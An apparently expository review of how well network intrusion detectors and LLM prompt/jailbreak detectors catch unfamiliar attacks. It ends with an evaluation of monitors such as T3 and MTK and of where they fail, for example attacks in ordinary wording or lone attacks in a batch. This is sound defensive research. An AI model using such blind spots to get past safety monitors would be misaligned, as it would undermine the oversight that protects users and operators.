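The first large blind tests came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a test network for DARPA that imitated the traffic of a government site, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types on it. Six research groups developed their systems on seven weeks of training data and tested them on two more weeks, which included new types of attack. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) reports that at ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm or crash a machine, and new remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to one.

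The 1999 evaluation used 58 attack types, and every system missed ten of them completely. Detection of new attacks was again poor. *The 1999 DARPA Off-line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) attributes this partly to signatures for old attacks that didn't generalise to new ones.

Much of the later research used a table that the organisers of a 1999 contest, the KDD Cup, made from DARPA recordings. Each row describes one connection by 41 features, such as its duration, attempts to gain administrator access, and the number of recent connections to the same machine. The table has serious flaws:

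- About 80% of its rows are attacks, because attacks that consist of single packets get one row per packet. On a real network almost all traffic is benign, which is why most alarms there can be false.
- Floods and probes (scans for weaknesses) fill millions of rows, while some of the most dangerous attacks have very few. A detector can therefore get an excellent overall score without catching the attacks that matter most.
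- The traffic is synthetic, many rows are near or exact copies of each other, and the attacks are more than 25 years old.

### Training with and without labels

Laskov, Düssel and colleagues (2005), in *Learning intrusion detection*, corrected the first two flaws before comparing detectors. They split the data by attack type and by network service, then drew samples of 2,000 connections in which exactly 5% were attacks and the types were as balanced as possible. One test used the same attack types as the training data, and the other used new ones. The table sorts them by KDD's own four categories, the last of which covers attacks that give an ordinary user administrator rights:

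| Category | Known types (22) | Unknown types (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | satan, portsweep, nmap, ipsweep | saint, mscan |
| Denial of service | smurf, neptune, teardrop, pod, land, back | mailbomb, udpstorm, apache2, processtable |
| Remote-to-local | guess passwd, ftp write, warezmaster, warezclient, imap, phf, multihop, spy | snmpguess, snmpgetattack, sendmail, named, worm, xsnoop, xlock |
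| User-to-root | rootkit, buffer overflow, perl, loadmodule | httptunnel, xterm, sqlattack, ps |

Seven of the methods were supervised, meaning they learned from connections labelled as normal or attack. These were a decision tree, nearest neighbours, a neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) and three linear classifiers. The other four were unsupervised, meaning they used no labels. They scored each connection by its distance from its nearest neighbours, from the centres of clusters or from the centre of the whole sample, on the assumption that attacks are rare and lie far from everything else.

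The supervised methods were clearly better than the unsupervised ones on known attacks. The decision tree detected 95% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. In a sample of 2,000 containing 100 attacks, that means 95 attacks detected and 19 false alarms. The neural network, the SVM and nearest neighbours were almost as good, and the linear classifiers were the worst of the seven supervised methods. Every supervised method got much worse on unknown attacks, where the SVM did best by a clear margin, followed by nearest neighbours. The unsupervised methods did about equally well on both tests, with roughly the same accuracy as the supervised methods on unknown attacks.

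Laskov and colleagues found that supervised methods were better than unsupervised ones on known attacks and about as good on unknown attacks, so a defender who already has labels would lose nothing by using supervised methods. They still concluded that unsupervised methods are the better practical choice if a defender expects unknown attacks. Their accuracy results alone don't support this conclusion, which depends on how much work labelling takes, since someone has to go through the traffic by hand.

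The test may also have put the supervised methods at a disadvantage. They were trained on connections from one part of the KDD data and tested for unknown attacks on another part, which Laskov and colleagues trace to the 1999 evaluation, so the normal traffic may have changed along with the attacks. The unsupervised methods apparently had no separate training stage and scored each connection against the others in the same test sample. If so, a change in normal traffic would hardly have affected them.

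Each of the 17 new types belongs to one of KDD's four categories, so none is an unseen class under that taxonomy. For example, mailbomb and udpstorm are floods like smurf, and saint is a scanner derived from satan. A defender with one specialist per category would have had training examples for all four. So even the 2005 result, which people often cite as a failure on novel attacks, comes from new types within familiar categories.

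### Old signatures and new vulnerabilities

Signature-based detectors can detect some new attacks, even though nobody has written rules for them. Hannes Holm tested this in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (2014). A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) describes how Holm used Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, to launch 356 attacks at a network protected by Snort. Snort's rules were older than 183 of the attacks. It detected 17% of those, compared with 54% of the attacks that the rules should have covered. After considering which of the matching rules were prone to false alarms or easy to evade, Holm gave 8.2% as a conservative estimate of the detection rate for new attacks.

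An old rule can catch a new attack because only part of the attack is new. An exploit typically has one piece that triggers the vulnerability and another, the payload, that does what the attacker wants, such as opening a remote command line. A rule that recognises the payload works whichever vulnerability the exploit uses. Some rules also look for general techniques, such as the long runs of do-nothing instructions that attackers use as padding when they overflow a program's memory. Attacks from one toolkit share payloads, so the detection rate might be lower against an attacker who writes everything from scratch.

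Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, argue that real zero-day attacks usually combine old and new parts in this way. They combined 42 recent incidents with two public databases to get 937 distinct vulnerabilities spanning about 20 years. Around 71% involved memory corruption, a long-familiar kind of bug. Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular logging library. If an attacker got the library to log specially written text, it would fetch and run code from the attacker's server. Attackers have long sought to run code remotely, but doing so through a logging library was new. The flaw had been in the library for more than eight years before its disclosure in 2021.

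Some researchers conclude that zero-day attacks rely on new vulnerabilities but seldom behave in new ways, so a detector that looks for strange behaviour may miss them. They say that attacks such as Heartbleed, which leaked the contents of servers' memory, and Spectre, which exploited the design of processors, often look statistically normal. They recommend putting more effort into finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

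The first half of this conclusion is partly true by definition. Both public databases list only attacks on vulnerabilities that were unknown at the time, so they couldn't contain a zero-day attack of any other kind. The second half depends on how broadly one describes behaviour. "Runs code remotely" covers thousands of attacks that have little in common in the bytes and packets a detector examines. The text that triggered Log4Shell was unusual for a log entry, but a detector that only counts packets and connections wouldn't have read it.

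Even so, the review changes what a defender can learn from a held-out-category test. Removing all floods from the training data simulates the arrival of a completely new kind of attack. If real attackers mostly find new ways to carry out familiar kinds of attack, researchers should also remove only the attacks that use particular vulnerabilities or tools and keep the rest of the category, as Laskov and colleagues did.

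### Unusual traffic and harmful traffic

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known case against anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning had succeeded at tasks such as spam filtering and product recommendation but was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems. One answer is that those tasks are classification problems with plenty of examples of every class, whereas an anomaly detector has examples of only one class and treats everything else as belonging to the other.

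Anomaly detection is unreliable because normal traffic isn't uniform. Someone installs a new program, a device breaks and sends the same request all night, or a popular link multiplies a website's visitors within minutes. These events are all unusual, but none is an attack. Denning hypothesized that attacks are abnormal, but an anomaly detector also needs the converse to hold, that abnormal activity is usually an attack.

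Sommer and Paxson's other main objection is that an alarm such as "This machine's web traffic doesn't match its profile" leaves the operator to work out whether anything bad has happened. They called this a semantic gap between the detector's output and what the operator needs to know. The gap is much smaller for a signature, which identifies a known attack. They suggested that machine learning is better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding unknown ones.

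One approach is to model smaller, more uniform parts of the traffic. In *Intrusion detection in computer networks by a modular ensemble of one-class classifiers*, Giacinto and Roli (2008) built an anomaly detector from several modules, each for a group of similar protocols or services. Email resembles other email more than it resembles file transfers, so each module has less variety to learn, and the designer can set a separate threshold for each. They report high detection rates and few false alarms on the KDD data. The operator can also see from an alarm which service behaved strangely, though not why. Because the modules divide up normal traffic rather than attacks, they aren't specialists in attack categories, and a defender can build the system without knowing any of those categories.

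Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, accept that practitioners are still sceptical of machine learning for network intrusion detection, and attribute this to how researchers evaluate it. Papers tend to show that a new method beats older ones and ignore what deployment would require, including the hardware. They re-tested existing methods for classifying malicious traffic in hundreds of configurations on four hardware platforms, and surveyed security practitioners. Better evaluation would help an operator choose a detector but wouldn't close the semantic gap.

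Other evidence supports Sommer and Paxson. Campos describes an experiment in which Verkerken and colleagues trained four unsupervised methods on one of two related datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and tested them on the other. All four had done well when trained and tested on the same dataset, but they did worse on the other dataset. A profile of normal use evidently describes one network at one time, so the defender has to rebuild it for each network and keep it up to date.

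### Forty-seven detectors on eleven datasets

Since Laskov and colleagues' test used a single flawed dataset, their result needed repeating elsewhere. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, tested 47 detectors on 11 datasets. They also removed one attack category at a time from the training data, which gave 58 further versions of the datasets. They deleted addresses, port numbers and timestamps so that no detector could succeed by memorising which machine the attacks came from. These are the averages for five of the detectors:

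| Detector | Uses labels | Accuracy | All attacks detected | Unknown attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | Yes | 94.8% | 82% | 38% |
| Random forest | Yes | 94.5% | 74% | 35% |
| AutoGluon (neural network) | Yes | 90.1% | 70% | 36% |
| FastABOD | No | 85.3% | 65% | 64% |
| FastABOD with boosting | No | 90.8% | 76% | 65% |

FastABOD is an outlier detector based on angles. Seen from a point far outside the data, the other points lie in roughly the same direction, so the angles between them vary much less than they do from a point in the middle. Boosting, which trains many weak copies of a detector and combines their votes, greatly improved FastABOD's accuracy but raised its detection of unknown attacks by only one percentage point. The ability to find new attacks therefore came from FastABOD itself, not from boosting.

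The result agrees in direction with that of Laskov and colleagues, but the advantage of unsupervised detection is much larger. Zoppi and colleagues found that boosted FastABOD tended to make fewer errors than XGBoost once unknown attacks made up more than about 10% of the test set. Hardly any real network has that much unknown attack traffic, so XGBoost would make fewer errors overall for most defenders. The reason to run FastABOD would be that a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

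It is hard to tell how many false alarms FastABOD would raise, because Zoppi and colleagues report accuracy and detection rates rather than false-alarm rates. They note that unsupervised methods tend to raise many false alarms, so the detectors in the table probably ran at different false-alarm rates. Labels also influenced the unsupervised results indirectly, because the team chose the settings for each detector that scored best on a measure comparing its verdicts with the true labels. A defender with no labelled attacks couldn't tune FastABOD this way.

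### Which new attacks look abnormal

Averages hide large differences between attacks. Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, used CICIDS2017, a set of 2.8 million recorded connections, and removed three attack types from training. Slowloris and Slowhttptest tie up a web server by keeping many slow connections open, and Bot is traffic from machines under an attacker's control. They then tested four detectors on these 13,261 attacks and an equal number of benign connections. The rates below come from their counts:

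| Detector | Training data | New attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | Benign and known attacks | 17.5% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network | Benign and known attacks | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| One-class SVM | Benign only | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Local outlier factor | Benign only | 38.0% | 16.3% |

Xu and Liu's results table lists a recall of 83.7% for the local outlier factor, but that figure is the share of benign connections it let through. The method detected 5,043 of the 13,261 attacks, or 38.0%.

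The one-class SVM's apparent lead over the other anomaly detectors does not hold for Bot, the only attack type from a new category. The SVM, which draws a boundary around benign traffic, caught 94.8% of Slowhttptest and 57.3% of Slowloris but only 4.4% of Bot, less than random flagging would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. Slowhttptest and Slowloris are denial-of-service attacks, and the classifiers' training data included other attacks of that kind. Both classifiers missed Bot completely. The local outlier factor caught 46.8% of it but flagged about one benign connection in six.

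The SVM also failed on well-known attacks. It caught about 1% of port scans and 0.1% of attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a remote login service, while the multi-layer perceptron caught over 98% of both. A port scan is recognizable because one machine makes thousands of connections, but each connection looks ordinary by itself. The SVM flagged port scans less often than benign traffic, so lowering the threshold moderately would have added false alarms much faster than it caught scans.

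### A comparison at similar false-alarm rates

These newer results don't show how much of the classifiers' disadvantage comes from their thresholds. The perceptron in the last table missed most new attacks but raised almost no false alarms, and it would have caught more attacks with a lower threshold.

*Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) allows a fairer comparison, although its purpose was to test Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The study compared Jev with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and two conventional detectors on 2,000 connections from NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the KDD data. Of these, 874 were benign, 826 were attacks of known types and 300 were attacks of types absent from the training pool. One conventional detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and learned from labelled examples.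 The other was an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that learned only from benign connections. Jev and Gemini received each connection's features and a description of each category.

Severo and colleagues give precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. Together with the detection rate, it allows us to calculate the false-alarm rates in this table:

| Detector | Labelled examples | False alarms | Known types detected | New types detected |
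|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Whole training pool | 2.4% | 76.4% | 26.3% |
| Isolation forest | Benign only | 2.1% | 64.3% | 57.3% |
| Jev | None | 2.4% | 66.5% | 62.2% |
| Jev | 5 | 4.9% | 79.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 5.9% | 84.2% | 68.7% |
| Random forest | 40 | 32% | 96.4% | 91.2% |
| Random forest | 5 | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows have nearly the same false-alarm rate. At that rate, the isolation forest, an anomaly detector, found more than twice as many new attacks as the fully trained random forest, but its detection rate on known attacks was 12 percentage points lower. Its advantage on new attacks in this test therefore didn't come from a looser threshold. Jev did slightly better than the isolation forest on both kinds of attack without any examples. But NSL-KDD has been public since 2009, so Jev and Gemini may have learned about it in training.

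In the last row, the random forest had only five training examples, one benign and one from each of the four attack categories. Because most of its examples were attacks, it labelled almost everything an attack. It caught every new attack but also flagged about 764 of the 874 benign connections. Its precision was still 0.598, but only because more than half of the test set consisted of attacks. If one connection in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 9,000 would be genuine.

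Jev also did worse than its average on new remote-to-local attacks. Even with examples, it caught only 15% to 26% of them, and Gemini caught at most 7%. In these attacks an outsider often only logs in or sends a request, so the connection can look ordinary.

### When a classifier does generalise

Sarhan and colleagues found that, for most attack categories, classifiers trained only on the other categories still detected most of the attacks, whereas the results so far suggest they would miss most of them. They used UNSW-NB15, a dataset with nine attack categories, removed each category in turn and trained a neural network and a random forest on the rest. The neural network detected 85.5% of the removed attacks on average and the random forest 80.7%, with false-alarm rates below 1%.

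The exception was Fuzzers, attacks that send a program random or malformed input to try to break it. The neural network caught 20% of these and the random forest 15%. When Sarhan and colleagues described the same traffic with a different set of features, these rates rose to 76% and 51%. But the new features lowered detection of Exploits, another category, from 90% to 81% for the neural network and from 94% to 59% for the random forest. The attacks were the same under both feature sets, so how new an attack was to the detector depended partly on the features.

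Sarhan and colleagues explain the pattern by how far the distribution of the features shifted when they removed each category. Most categories caused a small shift, and detectors usually found those easily. But the explanation doesn't fit every case. With the original features, Generic attacks caused the largest shift, twice that of Fuzzers, yet the neural network caught 96% of them.

The high averages probably overstate how well the classifiers detect new attacks. One commercial tool generated both the attacks and the benign traffic in UNSW-NB15, so removing a category still left many attacks from the same tool in the training data. Anything that distinguishes the tool's attacks from its benign traffic would help a detector recognise the missing category, as with the dataset shortcuts in collections of prompts. These differences may not help it detect real attacks, which don't come from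 the tool that generated its training data.

### One detector per attack against one for all

In *Network Intrusion Detection by Combining One-Class Classifiers* (2005), Giacinto, Perdisci and Roli made the most direct comparison of specialist detectors with a single detector on new network attacks. They trained 21 specialists on the KDD data, one for each attack type. Each was trained only on examples of its own attack and learned to recognise traffic close to the average example. Seven had so few examples that they also responded to large amounts of other traffic, so the team discarded them and kept 14.

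The system flags a connection if any of its 14 specialists scores it above a threshold, and labels it with the category of the highest-scoring specialist. The remote-to-local specialists raised too many false alarms under this rule, so the team tried two corrections. The loose one required a slightly higher score from those specialists. The strict one also required more than six of the 14 specialists to pass the basic threshold before the system reported a remote-to-local attack.

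For comparison they used the winner of the KDD Cup, a single system trained on all the known attacks together. The test set contained 19,091 attacks of types absent from training:

| System | New attacks detected | False alarms, as reported | False alarms, share of benign connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup winner | 7.0% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Specialists, strict version | 20.7% | 1.54% | About 8% |
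| Specialists, loose version | 80.7% | 6.03% | About 31% |

The last column corrects the false-alarm rates. The contest's published results show that the winner raised 331 false alarms. That is 0.11% of all 311,029 test connections, but the false-alarm rate is usually the share of benign connections flagged, and only 60,593 were benign, so the usual rate was 0.5%. The specialists' false-alarm rates also appear to be percentages of all test connections. Their missed-attack rates certainly are, because if they were percentages of attacks alone, the loose version would have missed fewer attacks in total than it missed among the new ones.

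The correction makes this result doubtful. The loose version caught four-fifths of the new attacks, but it also flagged nearly a third of benign traffic, which no operator could tolerate. It still did better than chance, since the winner would have caught only about 35% of the new attacks if it had flagged extra connections at random until it had as many false alarms. But a defender would lower the winner's threshold instead of flagging at random, and nobody reported how many new attacks that would catch. The specialists' errors also drew a larger total penalty under the contest's own scoring. This comparison therefore can't show that specialists detect more new attacks at a given false-alarm rate.

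False alarms predictably accumulate when detectors are combined. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) reports this effect with 12 detectors of unfamiliar traffic. Each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, but flagging traffic whenever any of them fired raised the rate to as much as 36%.

Campos compared three designs on newer data: one classifier that separates attacks from benign traffic, one that also names the attack, and a separate expert for each attack. The usual random split puts connections from the same attack into both the training and the test data. Since one attack can produce thousands of nearly identical connections, this makes scores far too high. Campos instead held out whole attack campaigns, or whole days where the data didn't mark the campaigns. The two-way classifier often kept an acceptable overall score under this stricter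 test, but the classifier that named attacks frequently missed the rarer types. The experts were better at specific threats but made the system more complicated to run.

This suggests that part of the benefit attributed to specialists comes from not forcing one model to choose among many labels. A defender who only needs to know whether traffic is malicious can avoid that problem with a single binary classifier. Campos's criticism of random splits also applies to Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti's test of specialists on other networks, because their baseline within each network used a random split. The specialists' scores on their original networks were probably too high, which may explain some of the apparent drop on other networks.

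In some of Campos's tests, the held-out day contained attacks made with tools that were absent from the training data, such as a different program for flooding a server, so the detectors had to recognise new types of attack within a known category. Campos excluded a category from the comparison of named attacks if it occurred on only one day and couldn't sensibly be merged with another, because holding out that day would have left no examples to train on. The excluded categories would have had no expert of their own, so the other experts would have had to catch those attacks.

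## Flagging inputs because they are unfamiliar

One way to find unfamiliar inputs is to build a profile of normal network traffic and compare new traffic with it. Another is to train a classifier on the known categories and check whether a new input produces normal outputs or internal values. Many of these methods come from image recognition, where researchers wanted programs that could label a picture "unknown". Other researchers have since applied them to network traffic and prompts.

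### Why an ordinary classifier always picks a known class

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its classes and outputs the most probable one. Suppose the classes are benign prompts, role-play, encoded text and misspellings. A poem that asks for help with a weapon still has to be assigned to one of these four, because there is no class for "none of these". If "benign" gets the highest probability, the classifier lets the poem through.

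A classifier can assign a high probability to its top class even when the input resembles no training example. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a linear classifier trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs. It labels everything on one side of a flat boundary "dog", however far away, so it would also label a raccoon on that side "dog".

Adding a class called "other" doesn't solve the problem of detecting unseen classes of attack, because the defender can only fill it with examples they already have. Rejecting inputs the classifier is unsure about doesn't solve it either, because a classifier can be confident about unknown inputs, as Boult points out in *Learning and the Unknown*.

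### Open-set recognition

In closed-set recognition, every class in the test also appears in the training data. In open-set recognition, some don't, and the system should label their members "unknown". Scheirer and colleagues measure how far a problem is from the closed case by its openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are those the system has to identify. A system trained to identify benign inputs and four attack categories has an openness of 0 if it meets only those five classes. Three new attack categories raise this to 12%, and 40 raise it to 55%. The formula counts classes without considering how different they are, so a new kind of flood counts as much as an attack unlike any other.

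The main idea is open-space risk. Open space is the region far from all known examples, where a classifier has no good basis for assigning a class. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns x to the class of interest and 0 if it doesn't. Let O be the open space that the classifier assigns to that class, and let S be a large ball containing both O and the class's training examples. The open-space risk is then

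R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

the share of the class's territory that lies in open space. Suppose a role-play specialist uses one measurement, which can range from −100 to 100. Its role-play examples lie between 2 and 5, and it flags everything above 2. If open space begins at 5, then 95 of the 98 units it flags are open space, a risk of 97%. An upper boundary at 6 would reduce the risk to 25%.

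Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f),

where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two. Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary on the far side of the class and adjusts both. Bendale (2016) extended the approach to deep neural networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, and proved that it keeps open-space risk bounded.

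Tight boundaries can make a specialist ensemble less safe. If each specialist recognises only inputs close to its own examples, and the system passes any input that none of them recognises, a new attack is more likely to get through than it would be with looser boundaries. Open-set recognition helps only if the system flags the inputs it labels "unknown". The boundary around benign inputs then matters most, because the system passes everything inside it.

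### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Most methods keep the classifier's design and compute a score from its logits or from its features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. In the table, e is the list of features for an input, μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which describes how much they vary within a class.

| Score | Formula | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
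|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | the largest of p₁, …, p_K | Low |
| Energy | −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) | High |
| Mahalanobis distance | the smallest value, over all classes c, of √((e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)) | High |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | the distance from e to the k-th closest training example | High |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the nearest class centre, relative to how much the features usually vary. If a feature usually varies little, a small change in it counts as a large distance.

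An invented example shows how the scores can conflict. A network has two features. Its attack examples are at (1, ±0.5) and (3, ±0.5), and its benign examples are at (−1, ±0.5) and (−3, ±0.5). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The attack logit is twice the first feature, the benign logit is the negative of the attack logit, and the second feature affects neither. The last column uses k = 1.

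| Input | Features | Maximum probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign prompt | (−2, 0) | 0.9997 | −4.0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Harmless prompt between the classes | (0, 0) | 0.50 | −0.7 | 2 | 1.12 |
| New attack with an odd second feature | (−2, 3) | 0.9997 | −4.0 | 6 | 2.69 |
| New attack with an extreme first feature | (−6, 0) | 1.0000 | −12.0 | 4 | 3.04 |
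| New attack in ordinary wording | (−2, 0.2) | 0.9997 | −4.0 | 0.4 | 1.04 |

The classifier labels all three attacks benign. Maximum probability and energy both rank the harmless prompt, which the classifier can't confidently classify, as the most suspicious input. Energy also ranks the attack at (−6, 0) as the most familiar. Both distances flag the first two attacks, but no score flags the third, which uses ordinary wording.

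Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that adjusting the formulas can't fix such errors. The defender wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but maximum probability and energy measure how strongly the classifier favours its known classes, and the two distances measure how unusual the input's features are. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, because its training didn't require it to learn features that distinguish aeroplanes from cats.

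Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. They also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images from large public datasets. It couldn't fully separate the harder sets, even though it was trained on unfamiliar images that a real detector wouldn't have, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell them apart.

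In other cases the information was there, but irrelevant features hid it. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one dataset worsened detection of others. Janssen's bound describes this difficulty for subtle attacks, where a test can't be sensitive in every direction at once.

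Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. A defender does not need to go that far, because a score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it tends to rise for attacks. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Setting a threshold from familiar data

A defender can set the threshold without examples of unknown attacks. They score familiar inputs held out of training, then choose the value that a fraction α of the scores exceed. With 1,000 inputs and α = 5%, the threshold lies just below the 50th-highest score. As before, this fixes only the false-alarm rate, and only for inputs of the same kind.

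Small samples make even the false-alarm rate imprecise. According to *Beyond AUROC*, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts can, by chance alone, produce a rate of up to about 9% on new prompts of the same kind.

For an anomaly detector, "familiar" inputs are benign ones, but for a score attached to an attack classifier they usually include known attacks as well, because the classifier already handles those.

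### The scores on network traffic

In 2023, *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* tested six scores, not including energy, on recorded traffic. The researchers trained a neural network on benign connections and three attack types, then measured how many connections from other attack types each score rejected as unfamiliar. Each threshold accepted about 95% of familiar traffic, including known attacks. They repeated the test with three different sets of training attacks.

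| Score | Unknown attacks rejected, set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 83.9% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| Variation when parts of the network are switched off at random | 48.1% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Maximum class probability | 33.9% | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| ODIN (class probability after a small change to the input) | 20.6% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, also after a small change | 20.7% | 32.3% | 33.4% |
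| Silhouette (closeness to one class centre compared with the others) | 9.5% | 25.4% | 17.9% |

Mahalanobis distance and ODIN did poorly even though the researchers had tuned both with some real unknown attacks, and excluded these from the test. They suspect that making small changes to the input works less well for traffic measurements than for pixels, which have a fixed range.

The scores often missed different attacks. With the first training set, nearest-neighbour distance caught 1% of one denial-of-service attack, while Mahalanobis distance caught all of it. The researchers therefore combined 12 detectors, applying the six scores to two versions of the network, and rejected a connection if any detector did. This ensemble caught between 93% and 99% of unknown attacks, but it raised the false alarm rate on benign validation traffic from 5% to as much as 36%. The rate would have reached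 46% if the detectors' false alarms had been independent, so they overlapped somewhat. A smaller ensemble of three detectors caught 92% to 97% of unknown attacks with about half the false alarms.

These detection rates include attacks recorded on a second network, which were unusually easy to catch. The ensembles also rejected over 70% of that network's benign traffic, and even rejected attacks from it that were of types they had trained on. They were evidently detecting the change of network as much as new types of attack. The researchers also left infiltration attacks out of the test because neither the classifier nor the scores detected them well, which makes the results look better than they would for a defender who faces those attacks.

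When the researchers trained the network only to separate attacks from benign traffic, instead of naming each attack, nearest-neighbour distance caught fewer unknown attacks with every training set (73.3%, 50.2% and 52.6%). Learning to tell known attacks apart apparently produced features that also distinguished new ones. A defender can get this benefit from a single network that learns the category labels, without a separate detector for each category.

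### Learning from safe prompts only

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, built a prompt detector, T3, that needs neither attacks nor a classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Three language models each convert a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Around every safe reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to contain that prompt's k nearest neighbours among the references. It records whether any ball contains the new prompt and how many do.
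3. It draws a similar ball around the new prompt, reaching to its k nearest neighbours in the batch of prompts under test. It records whether any safe reference lies inside this ball and what share of them do.
4. This gives 12 numbers, four for each language model. A statistical model fitted only to the values for safe prompts then flags unusual combinations.

The team used about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. They tested T3 on 18 benchmarks covering toxic language, hate speech, jailbreaks, other languages and harmless prompts that look harmful, and they report false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of each benchmark's attacks. The table compares the better of T3's two versions with PolyGuard, a dedicated guardrail.

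| Benchmark | T3, false alarms | PolyGuard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 2.0% | 53.2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 22.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 54.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59.0% | 78.0% |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% |
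| XSTest | 81.4% | 87.1% |

T3 is much better than PolyGuard on toxic language. But on five of the six attack benchmarks, it would have to flag between 45% and 81% of safe prompts to catch 95% of attacks, which is useless in practice. The headline result, a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval, is also generous to T3 because the "best baseline" was a guardrail with a false alarm rate of 75.2%. Perspective API, a commercial moderation service in the same table, had a rate of 51.7%, and it beat T3 on CivilComments with 14.1%.

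The low false-alarm rates depend on how the test was built. The safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, while the attacks came from other datasets. OffensEval consists of social media posts, so a detector could score well on it by flagging anything that reads like a post instead of a request to a chatbot. The team needed to include harmless posts to rule this out. The language test has the same weakness. Ganguly and colleagues report steady detection of harmful prompts in more than 14 languages, but they drew their safe prompts from a separate collection, so the result doesn't show how often T3 would flag a harmless question in Korean.

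In the third step, the result for one prompt depends on which others are in the batch. If a batch contains many similar attacks, each one's nearest neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and contains few safe references. An attack that arrives alone among ordinary prompts would have a larger ball and could look more normal. Without the two measures from this step, false alarms rose from under 2% to between about 20% and 35% on the benchmarks where the team tested this. The higher range is probably a better guide for a system that checks prompts one at a time.

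T3 did less well when the safe prompts resembled harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, its false alarm rate was 22%, compared with 15% for a small version of Llama Guard 3, even after the team had retrained T3 on 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

### Reading a model's internal states

Other detectors look for unusual activity inside the chatbot. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that follows a prompt through all the layers of the network. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak looks like a harmful request in some layers and like a benign one in others.

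MTK has 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the k = 10 nearest benign ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k,

where m_j is the number of harmful references closer than the j-th benign one. If the ten closest references are all benign, r is 5.5. If three harmful ones come before all of them, r is 8.5. The values of r across the layers form a trajectory, and an isolation forest trained on benign trajectories flags unusual ones.

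Zhang and colleagues built MTK without using any jailbreaks. Its average AUC against ten kinds of jailbreak was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of one kind of jailbreak on Llama 2 and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that look harmful. But those harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, as did 200 of MTK's benign references, so MTK already had examples of that type. The team also built the test jailbreaks from AdvBench, which supplied some of the harmful references.

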